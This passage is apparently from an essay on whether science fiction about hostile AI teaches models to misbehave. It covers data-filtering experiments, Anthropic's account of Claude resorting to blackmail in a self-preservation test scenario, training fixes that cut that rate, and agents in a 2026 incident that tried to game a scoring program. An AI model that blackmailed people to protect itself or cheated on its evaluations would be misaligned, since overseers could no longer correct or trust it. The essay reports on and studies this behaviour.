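The experiment is even weaker evidence about popular images. The filter removed documents that mentioned Skynet or HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*, but also those that mentioned OpenAI, Anthropic or large language models. It flagged more than 9% of the main training text, and the most common triggers were mostly technical terms. No version received extra stories about hostile machines alone, since the artificial documents mixed science fiction and film plots with news articles, lectures and research papers. We therefore can't infer from the fall from 45% to 31% what would happen if only the films were removed.

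Tice and colleagues tested fiction in which AI behaves well, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but it worked much less well than the plainer documents. They suggest that too much of the text in stories is scenery and plot, or that a small model can't apply the lesson of a friendly companion to a decision about deceiving its developers. If so, ordinary stories about evil machines may also influence a model less than people fear.

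### Whether fiction taught Claude to blackmail

In May 2026 Anthropic said it believed Claude's blackmail originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical account, adds that most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, whereas the blackmail test gave it tools and a dramatic situation that this training hadn't covered. The researchers think Claude treated the test as the beginning of a story and fell back on what it had learned about AI from text earlier in its training, most likely science fiction.

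On this account, the stories mattered because the safety training had a gap. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though its safety training applied only to the Claude character. This result supports the idea that the model was playing a part.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's "constitution", a statement of the principles it should follow, and on fiction about AI systems that behave well. The share of runs in which the model resorted to blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In other experiments, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

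This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' experiment, in which fiction produced disappointing results. But Anthropic's models were more capable, and its stories explained the characters' reasons at length, so either difference could account for the better result. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories mattered.

The improvements don't show that bad stories caused the blackmail either, since good stories could have reduced it whatever the cause. Kutasov and colleagues added good stories but didn't train a comparable model without the bad ones. They also nearly eliminated the misbehaviour with a small set of conversations, none involving science fiction, in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas. Their explanation is plausible, but the company was investigating its own product, and it would be less embarrassing for the company if the cause were old films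 rather than its training.

### From popular image to research subject

Because of this work, researchers now study the popular image of a hostile AI itself. They have lists of fictional villains to filter out and collections of stories in which AI behaves well. Another possible remedy, described in Transformer, is to label stories as good or bad during training so that a model can learn about villains without imitating them. Transformer also mentions a $5,000 grant to explore an "AI fiction publishing house".

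Stories about Skynet have shaped this research fairly directly, by raising the question of whether a model should be trained on them. Researchers can study this even if they find the stories ridiculous, because the work is about how the stories affect a model's behavior. Fiction probably explains only part of the interest, though, since the same experiments would be worth doing if safety papers were the only writing about hostile AI on the internet.

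The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment has also given people new ways to argue about the takeover story. A commenter on Turner's post expected opponents to say that the real problem was "silly doomers" speculating about evil machines. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to people who say that nobody should publish such scenarios in case they come true. Transformer reports that the *AI 2027* team thinks the effect could be good news, because a million stories about cooperative AI might make models cooperative. Results from Tice and colleagues partly support this idea, although plain documents worked better than stories in their experiment.

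### What would make the images fade

Robot images would probably become less common if another picture were just as easy to find. Stock libraries and search engines could do more to change this than a guide for editors, because they determine which pictures people see first. Google has changed its image results for other search terms after criticism. Photographs of chatbots, data centres and company bosses may gradually replace the robot anyway. Researchers could check this by counting how often each kind of picture appears in a few newspapers' AI articles every year, leaving out articles about actual robots.

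The takeover story will be harder to displace than the robot image because it doesn't depend on a supplier of pictures. It might lose its appeal if very capable AI agents held real power for many years and never tried to exceed their authority. A gradual loss of control is harder to tell as a story than a sudden takeover, but it might become equally familiar if a good novelist or film-maker took it up.

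An image can also last because it is partly right. Vertebrate embryos do resemble one another, even though Haeckel exaggerated how much. Likewise, parts of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face resembled a film, though the agents didn't try to seize power. Each incident like this will make the takeover story seem more realistic, even if most of the details differ.

If models learn some of their bad behaviour from stories, such incidents are weaker evidence that the storytellers understood machines, but the incidents are just as dangerous. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to understand a scoring program, which suggests a different cause in how developers reward models during training. The models in Tice and colleagues' experiment were too small to use tools or carry out long tasks, so the experiment can't settle the question. A company could train two much more capable models,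 one with stories about hostile AI and one without, and test whether both try to cheat.
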